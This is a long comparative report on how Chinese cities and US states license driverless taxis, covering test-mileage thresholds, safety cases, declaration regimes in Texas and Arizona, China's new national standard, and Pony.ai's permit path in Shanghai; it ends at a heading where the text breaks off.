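# How China and the United States license driverless taxis, and what this shows about their capacity to govern AI

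## Who decides whether a car may drive without a driver

A robotaxi is a taxi that an automated system drives, with or without a member of the operator's staff on board. In a growing number of cities, nobody sits in the driver's seat. Huanqiu's *中国信通院发布专题报告* summarizes a review of 2025 by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese state research institute, which says that China and the United States lead the business. Neither country's national legislature has yet passed a law that governs these cars on the road. Lower levels of government decide whether the cars may carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. An operator needs approval from the city in China and from the state in the United States, if the state requires it.

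Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the American leader. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, puts its San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars in December 2025. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing, reports over a million Waymo passenger trips a month across the state in September 2025. Tesla runs robotaxis in Austin, and Amazon's Zoox opened a service in Las Vegas in September 2025. General Motors has given up on Cruise, once Waymo's main rival. In China the main operators are Apollo Go, a service of the search company Baidu, and the younger firms Pony.ai and WeRide. The institute's review reports that Apollo Go has provided more than 17 million rides in 22 cities worldwide. Over a hundred of its cars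 stalled at once in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, so it had at least that many there.

### A trip with an empty driver's seat

Engineers grade automation from Level 0 to Level 5 on a scale published by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. China has its own standard, which is broadly similar according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a continually updated guide whose compiler used language models and says it is not authoritative. Up to Level 2, the human drives with the car's help. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, such as a traffic jam, but may ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over as long as it stays within its set conditions. A Level 5 car would drive itself in any conditions, but no one sells one.

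Robotaxis are Level 4. Their automated driving system, the hardware and software that together do all the driving while engaged, can make a trip only within its operational design domain: the roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather in which its makers designed it to drive. (Chinese texts use "design operating conditions", a slightly wider term.) On a winter evening in San Francisco, for example, a pickup point two streets outside the approved area would rule out a ride, and thick fog might too. Inside the domain, the car steers, brakes and yields on its own.

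A power cut can darken traffic lights, as one did in San Francisco in December 2025, and leave a driverless car stopped at a junction that its software cannot resolve. Remote staff can then help in two ways under California's rules. A remote assistant gives the software advice, for instance that the junction is clear, and the software keeps driving, while a remote driver drives the car over the network. If neither works, the car should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop, ideally at the curb. If it instead stops in a traffic lane and stays there until a person retrieves it or drives it away, California counts this as a vehicle immobilization.

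A car with an empty driver's seat can still have someone watching it. Chinese rules formally assign this job to a safety officer, who may sit in the car or in a control room and must intervene when something goes wrong. Shanghai's measures, in force since October 30, 2026, set a default of one remote safety officer per car and allow the authorities to approve as few as one for every three. An operator with one officer per car saves no wages by removing the driver, so the ratio can matter to its business almost as much as permission to run without one.

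### China: three ministries and a city

In China, three ministries share responsibility for driverless cars. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approves vehicle models for sale. The Ministry of Public Security runs the traffic police, who register cars and enforce traffic rules, and the Ministry of Transport oversees commercial passenger and freight transport. Vehicles go through type approval: a manufacturer submits a model, the state examines it, and only models in an official catalogue may be sold. Robotaxis fitted this system badly because examiners had no mandatory national standard for what driving software must be able to do. The standards authorities issued one, GB 44721-2026, on July 30, 2026. It requires Level 3 and Level 4 systems to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027.

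The ministries had bridged the gap in 2021 with joint national rules for trials. The rules provide for road testing and then "demonstration application", in which cars carry people or goods on a trial basis. Provincial and city authorities choose the roads and judge the applicants. Under Chinese law, ministerial documents of this rank generally cannot create administrative licenses or penalties, which require higher-ranking legal instruments. This probably explains why the procedure, which in effect grants a permit, is worded so oddly. The company declares that its car is safe, a group of city departments "confirms" the declaration, and the police issue a temporary plate.

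In Shenzhen, the southern technology center, the transport department, the industry department and the traffic police form such a group. Under the city's 2022 regulations, available in English as the Shenzhen People's Congress' *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone* (2024), this "joint working mechanism" writes and applies the trial rules. As first adopted, the regulations required a driver in every car below full automation once it had left the trial stage, so a Level 4 taxi could run without one only under the trial provisions. Those provisions also let the city open a whole district to trials. Pingshan, in the east of the city, opened in this way, and since May 2026 a working group there has reviewed applications for driverless testing and for paid driverless service. The district's Development and Reform Bureau, which normally handles economic planning, leads the group.

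Shenzhen is a special economic zone, and the national legislature authorizes such zones to adapt national laws within their borders. This allowed the city to put all this into local law four years before the national legislature took up the subject. Shenzhen amended its regulations in May 2026, and the new text has been in force since July 1. Wuhan's regulations took effect in March 2025, Beijing's in April 2025 and Chongqing's on November 1, 2026. Beijing and Wuhan cannot rely on the power given to special economic zones. Their regulations rest on the ordinary rule that a local legislature may act where the state has not yet legislated, provided that it contradicts no higher law. Under the same rule, local provisions that conflict with a national law lapse once that law takes effect.

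The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann called this way of governing "experimentation under hierarchy" in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008), and the hierarchy matters as much as the experimentation. Cities tested the cars. But after the Wuhan stall the central government suspended new permits nationwide, according to Bloomberg reporting that Gioino cites. A Chinese city can decide whether a car may drive without a driver only as long as the central government allows it to.

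A revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which dates from 2003 and was written for human drivers, would settle the matter nationally. It has moved slowly. According to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), government agencies asked for public comment in 2015 and again in 2021, but the State Council, China's cabinet, submitted a bill only in August 2026. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws, gave the bill its first reading on August 25 and took public comments until September 26. Nine of the 170 articles form a chapter on automated driving, with provisions on testing, data, suspension and liability. The chapter has no legal force until the bill passes. As of November 21, the bill had had only one reading, and NPC Observer, which tracks the legislature, expects passage after three, so 2027 is the earliest realistic date. Caixin's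 *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes the revision as the nationwide framework that large-scale commercial service requires, which shows how provisional the cities' arrangements still are.

### The United States: the car and the driving

American law regulates the vehicle separately from its operation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the federal transportation department, sets safety standards for vehicles but does not approve models before sale. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle complies, and the agency checks later. It investigates complaints and crashes, and can require a recall if it finds noncompliance, a defect or an unreasonable risk. An investigation generally takes 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*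 (2026).

The federal standards cover such things as brake hoses, mirrors and airbags, but not whether software can drive. A Level 4 car that meets them, with a steering wheel and pedals, therefore needs no federal permission to drive itself. Most Level 4 cars so far have kept these controls. A company that wants to leave them out must petition for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. By March 2026 NHTSA had granted one, to the delivery company Nuro, and was considering another for Zoox. In June it proposed to drop the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

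The United States does not yet have a federal standard for how well an automated vehicle must drive. The US Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in a press release of September 3, 2026, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. These standards may take some time, because NHTSA has completed one rule on automated vehicle technology since 2018, and ten others were still unfinished in March 2026.

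The states regulate how cars operate on the road, as they always have through traffic law and driver's licenses, and each can choose whether to pass a law on automated vehicles. California passed one in 2012, allowed tests with a driver in 2014 and began allowing driverless cars in 2018. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and for deployment, meaning operation beyond testing, while the California Public Utilities Commission decides who may carry paying passengers. In June 2026, 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver, and six had received a permit to test without one. Virginia has no specific law on automated vehicles. A group of its legislators voted in August 2026 to recommend a phased pilot under the state's motor vehicle department, and All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that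 Waymo cars with human drivers are already mapping roads in northern Virginia.

Local officials in the United States mostly have to petition the state, while their counterparts in Shenzhen would be on the panel. In January 2023 San Francisco's county transportation authority urged the commission to refuse Waymo commercial service throughout the city, listing emergency calls about cars that blocked traffic or drove erratically, some of them for hours. The commission approved the service that August anyway. Arlington, the Virginia county across the river from Washington, had no seat in the legislators' group, and in November 2026 its board chair could do little more than tell a local news site that the county wanted a voice.

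### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress has tried to settle this division of labor before. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*, the House of Representatives unanimously passed a SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate's counterpart never reached the floor. Another attempt failed in 2021. The current bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390), would amend NHTSA's authority over vehicles with automated driving systems and limit what states and localities may regulate. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced it on February 5, and a House subcommittee advanced it 12 to 11 five days later. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, had withdrawn her name and voted no, though she still predicted that a bipartisan law would eventually pass.

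The limit on the states is the central issue. A company that hopes to serve thirty states would much rather satisfy one set of rules than thirty. But NHTSA has no standard of driving competence yet, and in a state like California, the state's requirements are the only ones a robotaxi must meet before it drives alone. Whether it is wise to displace them depends on whether a federal standard replaces them at the same time.

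The bill has not left committee, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. In June, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) found no bipartisan agreement on it. Unfinished bills expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will almost certainly have to introduce a new one in a House that Democrats control.

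The bill that has advanced furthest does not cover taxis. The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transportation package, would direct the department to write a national safety standard for automated commercial vehicles, chiefly trucks and buses, within two years. A manufacturer would have to show, in a documented "safety case", that its vehicle performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. The House transportation committee approved the package by 62 votes to 2 on May 22, 2026, but the full House has not, contrary to the title of Peters and colleagues' article. The package was still not law in mid-November, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026). Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee next, has said that he will not start from scratch. Driverless trucks in the United States may well face a federal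 test of driving competence before driverless taxis do.

Other measures are narrower. Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would set national standards to keep automated vehicles out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's July report, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). A separate bill would ban connected Chinese vehicles from the American market, regardless of how well they drive. Claims Journal's *Bill to Ban Chinese Cars Headed for Vote Next Week, Moreno Says* (2026) reports that the bill's co-sponsor, Senator Bernie Moreno, expects a vote in the second week of December.

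### What governance capacity means

Legal authority to decide matters little if the decision has no effect on the cars. Political scientists call a government's ability to carry out its decisions state capacity. Michael Mann, in *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984), distinguished a ruler's power to decide without consulting society from infrastructural power, the ability to reach into society and carry decisions out. A government can have a great deal of the first and very little of the second. Francis Fukuyama, in *What Is Governance?* (2013), defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. This definition is useful for comparing China with the United States because it separates how well a state regulates from whether its form of government is a good one.

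For a technology in private hands, governance capacity comes down to a state's ability to set requirements, learn what is happening, intervene, and make the responsible party bear the cost. Fukuyama advised against measuring it by results, because results have too many other causes, and the advice fits robotaxis well. A city with few crashes may have a good regulator. It may also have a careful operator, or wide dry streets and a small fleet. The regulator's own position is a better guide, and five questions bring it out:

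1. What must an operator prove before its cars enter traffic without a driver, and who checks the proof?
2. What can the regulator see once the cars are running, and how much of that does it know only because the operator chose to report it?
3. Can the regulator stop a fleet, or part of one, and does it have grounds for deciding when the cars may return?
4. Who bears the cost when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule or hurts somebody?
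5. Does the regulator have the means to do all this: money, people who understand the software, and enough independence to refuse a company?

Neither country keeps regulating driverless cars separate from promoting them, which raises doubts about the regulators' independence. The Shenzhen regulations that assign supervisory duties also commit the city to favorable policies for the industry. The US federal strategy of September 2026 lists promoting American innovation alongside safety among its objectives. Fukuyama paired capacity with autonomy for this sort of reason, because expert staff are of limited use to an agency whose superiors have already decided the answer.

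## Testing before the driver is removed

Even a regulator that is free to refuse a company needs grounds to do so, and the entry rules determine what those are. California and Shenzhen's Pingshan district both require a company to drive a set distance with someone at the wheel, then a further distance with nobody at the wheel, before its cars can go into service. Texas and Arizona set no distance. A company there declares that its cars meet a short list of conditions, and the state largely relies on that declaration. All four sets of rules are in force, and in July 2027 China will add a national examination of the driving system.

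### Pingshan's route to an empty seat

To apply in China, a company declares that its car is safe, and city departments then confirm the declaration. Since March 2026, Tianjin has also required a third-party evaluation between these two steps. Under Shenzhen's amended regulations, a company that tests without the departments' approval can be fined 100,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $14,000 to $70,000), and the police seize the car.

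Pingshan's implementing rules have been in force since May 28, 2026. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, they require at least 15,000 kilometers (about 9,300 miles) of road testing inside the district before a vehicle type makes its first trip with an empty driver's seat. Up to five matching vehicles may pool their distance, so five cars that each cover 150 kilometers a day would finish in 20 days.

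The company can then test without a driver. After at least 8,000 kilometers of driverless testing, it may begin driverless demonstration, with people or goods aboard. Each car must then complete 240 hours or 1,000 kilometers of driverless demonstration before it can join a first driverless commercial pilot, where passengers may pay. A taxi that averages 25 kilometers an hour reaches 1,000 kilometers in 40 hours, so cars will seldom need the full 240 hours.

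To apply, the company needs not only the required test distance but also a remote monitoring system through which its staff can see each car's condition and intervene. Outside the trials, Shenzhen's amended regulations now allow a Level 4 car to run without a driver, but only on roads and in areas that the traffic police designate.

Other districts have chosen very different numbers. A draft rule from Longhua, also in Shenzhen, would require a company to complete 24 months and a million kilometers of testing and demonstration, including 100,000 kilometers in Shenzhen, before starting a commercial pilot. It would also exclude any company responsible for a crash that killed or seriously injured someone in that time. Pingshan accepts 30,000 kilometers of earlier demonstration or pilot service anywhere in China, or 10,000 in the district. The two rules count slightly different kinds of driving,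 but such a wide gap within one city suggests that officials have no agreed method for setting the figure.

### Track tests and results from other cities

On a closed track, an examiner can use a dummy to stage a child running out between parked cars, and repeat the test, rather than wait for this to happen on a public road. A Beijing draft standard for closed-course tests of passenger cars would require the car to respond to traffic lights, obstacles, pedestrians, cyclists and the movements of nearby vehicles. The car would also have to make an emergency maneuver, reach a minimal risk condition, park, and hand over control when a person intervenes. The draft has separate groups of tests for driverless operation and for the connection between the car and its control center, and an annex describes tests at night and in special weather.

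Chinese cities generally want an outside body to do the testing. The 2022 rules of the Chongqing Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization required a closed-course report from a national-level vehicle inspection institution. The consultation draft of Shanghai's 2026 measures let the city's working group commission third-party laboratories for testing and assigned monitoring to a public data platform.

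The number of cars that must pass has fallen. In 2019 the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology limited a first application to five cars. Together they had to complete 5,000 kilometers of closed-course driving, some of which could be simulated, with at least 100 kilometers per car and 1,000 for one of them. The Shenzhen Municipal Transport Bureau later proposed, in a note on its draft citywide rules, function tests on at least 2% of a first batch, or two cars in a batch of a hundred, plus 1,000 kilometers of driving. The bureau said it wanted to reduce applicants' costs and pointed to faster progress in Beijing, Guangzhou and Wuhan. A revised version of the citywide rules took effect on June 1, 2026, and under the amended regulations city departments are now to support batch testing of matching cars.

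Testing two cars in a hundred can be defended because every copy of a driving program makes the same decisions from the same inputs. A hundred cars running it therefore have far more in common than a hundred human drivers. But a sample can miss a difference between the cars, such as a badly mounted sensor, so evidence that the cars match is crucial. Shenzhen's draft would accept proof that the model is in a government catalogue, and would otherwise have a third party compare the vehicles.

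Cities also accept one another's results. Under Shenzhen's amended regulations, a company that has tested a car elsewhere in China can reuse its application and test records if it adds a safety declaration for Shenzhen. The draft citywide rules supported similar recognition between Shenzhen's districts, and Beijing and Tianjin also make some provision for outside results. Pingshan nevertheless requires its 15,000 kilometers to be driven locally. Accepting outside results while requiring local driving makes sense if a car's ability to detect pedestrians carries over from Wuhan to Shenzhen but its ability to handle a particular junction does not.

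Beijing and Shanghai follow the same broad sequence as Pingshan. Beijing's measures of October 2025 require companies to operate with a safety officer before they operate driverless. Shanghai's current measures vary the requirements by level of automation, road risk and stage of the trial. Any mileage rule has the weakness that the software may change after completing the required kilometers, so Shanghai requires a company to get the working group's approval before it makes a material change to the software, key components or operating conditions. Smaller updates during testing need only documents.

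### California's two rounds of 50,000 miles

California set no minimum test distance for moving from one permit to the next until its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. Some of their provisions take effect in stages. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles at each phase. It can apply for a driverless testing permit after 50,000 miles with a test driver aboard, and it can apply to deploy after another 50,000 miles without one.

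Summaries of the new rules differ on that second round. The California Assembly's hearing paper mentions only the 50,000 miles with a driver for light vehicles, required for either a driverless testing permit or a deployment permit. But Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington that cites the regulation by section, gives the minimum before driverless commercial deployment as 100,000 miles, which matches the department's account. The hearing paper may be worded this way because California also issues deployment permits for Level 3 cars, which keep a human in the driver's seat.

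California requires 100,000 miles of driving before driverless cars can go beyond testing, about seven times Pingshan's 23,000 kilometers (some 14,300 miles). Neither requirement would delay a serious company for long. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 100,000 miles in 100 days. California's permit holders together logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them driverless. The mileage requirement mostly affects newcomers. Trucks must drive much farther, 500,000 miles at each phase, including 100,000 in California.

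A company that has driven the required miles may apply, and the department then judges the application. It "shall approve" a testing application that is sufficient and meets the requirements, and it decides what is sufficient. For deployment, it must give public notice and find that the company has tested enough to show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury, a phrase the regulation does not define. A company needs a modified permit for seven kinds of change, including a change in the days of operation, and may have to drive more miles and submit more documents to get one.

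### What goes into a safety case

The main new document in a California application is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. It starts with a broad claim, for instance that a taxi poses no unreasonable risk on San Francisco streets at night. The engineers divide this into narrower claims, such as that the car detects pedestrians in the dark or that it stops safely if a computer fails. They keep dividing until each claim rests on a track result, a set of simulations, a training record or other evidence that a reviewer can inspect. The reviewer can then check whether the evidence is sound, whether the narrow claims together establish the broad one, and whether the engineers missed any hazards.

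California requires evidence in at least 14 areas. The department evaluates the argument itself and may hire outside experts. It kept the requirement despite objections from some commenters that it went beyond the industry's definitions, including the one in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. The federal government has no comparable requirement. For nearly a decade NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on. According to Inside Global Tech, most of these are high-level descriptions of the product.

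Companies do write fuller safety cases for themselves. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, sets the absence of unreasonable risk as the overall goal and sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's architecture, how it drives, or daily operation. This approach examines safety much more thoroughly than a mileage count does. But Waymo chose the criteria and decided whether its cars had met them, and nobody outside the company had the power to reject the result.

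An aviation accident shows the risk of letting companies write their own safety cases. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although it had a completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe and had treated the work as paperwork. The usual remedy is a reviewer who expects to find errors. California has given itself the authority to do that review, so the value of its safety cases will depend on how well the department's staff can judge them.

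The new rules may not last in their present form. The California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have promised to sue, and some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

### Declarations in Texas and Arizona

Texas sets no minimum test mileage and conducts no driving test before it authorizes a commercial driverless service. A 2017 law allowed a car to run without a driver, and without permission from any state agency, if it could obey traffic law, had a recording device and insurance, and complied with federal standards. Senate Bill 2807, which the legislature passed in 2025, has required companies to get state authorization for commercial service without a human driver since May 2026. The applicant gives the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles a statement that its vehicles meet the conditions of the 2017 law and can reach a minimal risk condition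 if the automated system fails, along with a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the cars.

Arizona's 2021 statute is much the same. Before a company runs a car with nobody at the wheel, it must submit a plan for interactions with police and a written statement acknowledging that the car complies with federal law, can follow traffic rules, will reach a minimal risk condition after a failure, and has the necessary registration and insurance. The company also accepts that the police may cite it for violations.

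A company's declaration mainly deters dishonesty. The company takes a legal risk if it signs knowing that its cars cannot handle a school crossing. If it wrongly believes they can, the state has no procedure for discovering the mistake before the cars fail on the road. The argument for relying on declarations is still respectable, because state officials are poorly placed to judge driving software in advance, a company has a great deal to lose from a serious crash, and the state can act afterward.

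### China's national test of the driving system

City rules determine whether a company may run a trial. GB 44721-2026, China's mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, will apply to the vehicle as a product from July 2027, when it replaces a recommended standard from 2024. It covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking.

China's mandatory safety standard for autonomous vehicles has three layers. First, the manufacturer must have a safety management process that covers the system's whole life, from design to operation after sale (Cheng, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*), and a safety file that documents the process. Second, the system must meet requirements for how it switches on, drives, hands over and informs its users, and must be at least as safe overall as a qualified and attentive driver. Third, inspectors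 review the file and run tests to confirm its contents. Manufacturers must also run their own simulation, field and road tests during development, according to Newsgd's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

The safety file resembles California's safety case, but the Chinese standard adds a benchmark and a set of tests. Each kind of test makes up for a weakness in another. A track test is realistic and repeatable, but it covers only a limited number of situations, and a company that knows them can tune its software to pass. Road testing produces unplanned situations, but dangerous ones are rare. Simulation can repeat a near miss thousands of times with small variations, but the results are useful only if the simulated world behaves like the real one. A separate national standard on simulation, in force since January 2026, therefore includes requirements for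 the credibility of the simulation tools.

"Qualified and attentive driver" is a sensible benchmark, but inspectors need numbers to test a car against it. A 2020 United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping offers one way to provide them. It models a careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognize that another car is cutting in and a further 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then brakes hard. At 60 kilometers an hour, this driver travels about 19 meters before the brakes come on. The automated system must avoid any collision that the model driver would have avoided. This works well for a car cutting in on a highway, but it is much harder to specify what an attentive driver does at a crowded junction where the traffic lights have failed and everyone is improvising.

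Older driving software has separate parts that detect objects, predict their movement and plan a path, and an inspector can examine each one. The newest "end-to-end" software uses one neural network to turn camera images into driving decisions, so there may be no intermediate step to check. On November 10, 2026, the national automotive standards committee published draft guidance on testing end-to-end systems, which will not be binding and is open for comment until December 10.

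The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would add an examination closer to a learner's driving test. Under Article 96, when a manufacturer or importer applies for approval of an automated vehicle, a qualified testing institution would have to confirm that the vehicle complies with road traffic rules. A separate mandatory standard, which entered public consultation on September 3, 2026, would set the contents of the test and take effect 12 months after publication. A car that passed and completed registration could use its automated mode anywhere within its design operating conditions, and the manufacturer would have to prevent the mode from being switched on outside them. The revision has not passed, so the test is not yet required.

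These national rules will probably matter mainly once robotaxis leave the trial stage. Shanghai, for example, allows a vehicle into commercial operation only if its model is in the industry ministry's catalogue. In 2025 the ministry gave conditional approval to two Level 3 models. A company with a few Level 4 test cars on temporary plates will still deal mostly with the city's working group.

### What 50,000 miles can rule out

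When a company finishes its required miles without killing anyone, the regulator can estimate an upper limit on the system's death rate. If the system causes deaths at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the probability that it causes none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). Setting that probability at 5% gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Then *rn* is about 3, so the upper limit on *r*, with 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*.

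For 50,000 miles, 3/*n* comes to 6,000 deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA estimates that there were about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2025. Driving 50,000 miles without a death therefore rules out only systems that are more than 5,000 times as deadly as an average driver. The table applies the same formula to other distances, assuming that one unchanging system drove each distance in full.

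| Distance driven without a death | Death rate that the record rules out, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 15,000 km (Pingshan, before the first driverless test) | above 32,000 |
| 50,000 miles (California, each phase) | above 6,000 |
| 100,000 miles (California, both phases) | above 3,000 |
| 1 million km (Longhua's draft, before a commercial pilot) | above 480 |
| 34.55 million km (all test driving in Shanghai in 2025) | above 14 |
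| 273 million miles | above 1.1 |

The Shanghai figure, from the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026), combines 932 vehicles from 41 companies. Even if all of them had run the same software and nobody had died, the record could not show that the software was as safe as an average American driver. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 years to show with statistical confidence that they matched the human death rate. The right benchmark is probably stricter, because the human average includes drunk drivers and fast rural roads, and a sober taxi driver on city streets presumably does better.

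The limit of 6,000 is not an estimate of how dangerous the cars are. Driving 50,000 miles without a death is almost no evidence that a system is safe or dangerous, because nearly any system would do it. One that was a hundred times as deadly as the average driver would still have about a 95% chance of doing so.

Ordinary crashes are much more common than deaths, but still too rare for such a short test to be informative. American drivers have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles. An average driver would complete 50,000 miles without one about nine times in ten, and a system with ten times that crash rate would do so more than a third of the time. A crash-free test becomes unlikely only when the system's crash rate is around thirty times the human rate.

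The threshold catches frequent faults. A car that strands itself once every 5,000 miles on average will do so about ten times in 50,000 miles, and the chance that it never does is less than 1 in 20,000. Mileage can also expose software that crashes every week or a car that cannot make a common left turn, and it shows that the company can keep a fleet running and record what happens. This is useful to know before the driver is removed, so a threshold is worth keeping even though it cannot measure the risk of death.

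Miles driven with a test driver are harder to interpret because, when the driver takes over just in time, the software's failure doesn't appear in the crash record. Counting interventions would be more informative than counting crashes. Tianjin's draft safety assessment, which closed for comment in October 2026, would consider the rate of critical interventions and the share of driving done in automated mode, as well as the distance. Companies would still have to agree on what makes an intervention critical.

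Test drivers also do not always step in. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a driver aboard struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's cars had already driven around two million miles in automated mode, forty times California's present threshold for a phase. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The driver had been looking at a phone. A mileage rule would not have kept the car off the road, but a reviewer with a safety case might have, by asking how the software treated jaywalkers.

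Some faults appear only under rare combinations of conditions, so a test car could drive for months without triggering them. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign after tiny rounding errors made a diagnostic program wrongly report that the car had lost track of its position. The program shut down the automated system, and the crash followed within 2.5 seconds, according to the California Assembly's paper. An engineer might find such a fault by examining the code or feeding it strange inputs.

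Other faults appear only when there are many cars. Five cars in Pingshan can complete the required 15,000 kilometers without a fault, but even a longer test of the same five would not show what happens when a hundred cars depend on the same servers and remote staff. The Wuhan stall was this kind of failure, at least in its scale. Before approval, a regulator can look for such faults by making the company cut the network connection to a group of cars and show where they stop. After approval, it can look for them by letting the fleet grow in steps.

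## Permission to carry paying passengers and add vehicles

In Shanghai, a company needs new permission before it can charge fares, and it can add only a limited number of taxis at a time. In California, two state agencies must agree before a company can charge passengers for driverless rides, but after that, companies have largely decided for themselves how many cars to send out.

### Pony.ai's route through Shanghai

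Shanghai's 2022 rules set out four stages: road testing, demonstration application, demonstration operation and commercial operation. In demonstration application, a company carries goods or volunteers who have accepted the risks. In demonstration operation, it may charge. In commercial operation, it runs as a normal business under ordinary transport licenses. News reports often call the third stage "commercial" too, so a launch they describe as commercial in Shanghai is usually still a trial.

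Pony.ai has worked through the first three stages, with some repetition. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai greenlighted to conduct pilot operation of autonomous cars* reports that Pony.ai joined the taxi company Jinjiang in May 2023 to run taxis in Jiading, a district in the northwest of the city. That July it received one of the first road-testing permits for Pudong, the large district east of the Huangpu River. On July 4, 2024, the city gave four companies, including Pony.ai, permits for driverless demonstration application. Pony.ai's permit covered 205 kilometers of designated routes in Pudong, according to Caixin Global's *Pony.ai, SAIC Motor Get Green Light to Operate Unmanned Robotaxis in Shanghai* (2024). The permits allowed 20 robotaxis in all. Lin-gang Special Area's *Shanghai plans to launch driverless taxis for public use in Aug* adds that the rides were to be free and that, despite the driverless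 permits, a safety operator would stay aboard at first.

To start charging passengers, a robotaxi company must meet the city's rules for demonstration operation, in force from January 2023 until the end of 2027. It needs 200,000 kilometers of automated test driving, including 5,000 by each car, on every road in the area it wants to serve. It must also complete at least 20 passenger trips, chosen at random and supervised by a third party, with no traffic violation, no human takeover and no crash for which it is responsible. Twenty trips is a small sample. A car that needed a takeover on one trip in 20, on average, would still pass about 36% of the time. The random selection is more valuable than the number of trips, because it prevents the company from rehearsing them.

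The company then submits an operating plan and a safety declaration. The city's transport commission has a third party examine them and, with the industry commission and the police, convenes a panel of experts. If the panel is satisfied, the commission issues a notice to the company, and the transport authorities issue an operating certificate for each vehicle. These rules are mainly designed for taxis with staff aboard. Pudong has had its own legislation on driverless cars since February 2023, which probably explains why paid driverless service began there.

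Shanghai issued its first eight demonstration-operation permits on July 26, 2025 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services*, 2025). Pony.ai and Jinjiang opened their paid service on August 1 in Jinqiao and Huamu, two parts of Pudong. It runs from 7:30 a.m. to 9:30 p.m., Monday to Friday (Zhu and Yang, 2025). Passengers pay 14 yuan for the first 3 kilometers, 2.7 yuan for each of the next 12 and 3.6 yuan for each kilometer after that (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai rolls out commercial robotaxi service*, 2025). A 10-kilometer ride therefore costs 32.9 yuan, or about $4.60, which is comparable to a traditional taxi fare.

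Permits can limit driverless taxis to fewer hours and roads than their software can handle. A Pony.ai taxi may not take a paying passenger in Jinqiao at ten in the evening, even if it drives well at that hour. Shanghai officials have said they want to extend driverless zones across Pudong and then to districts such as Fengxian and Minhang.

The fourth stage requires the vehicle to be listed in the national government's catalogue. Shanghai's current measures also require a police registration and an operating permit for the vehicle, and a road-transport license for the operator, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The city and its police can handle everything except the catalogue listing. The consultation draft of the measures would also have accepted an "equivalent" product approval, but the guide's summary of the final text mentions only the catalogue. If the final text dropped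 that alternative, Shanghai can take a robotaxi up to the point of ordinary business, but no further unless the national government lists the vehicle.

A new Shanghai taxi ordinance probably does not change this. The city's legislature adopted it on November 20, 2026, and a local broadcaster reports that it takes effect on December 20. The October draft promised in general terms to promote automated driving in taxi services "in accordance with law" and kept the existing licenses for taxi and ride-hailing companies.

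### Five cars, then thirty at a time

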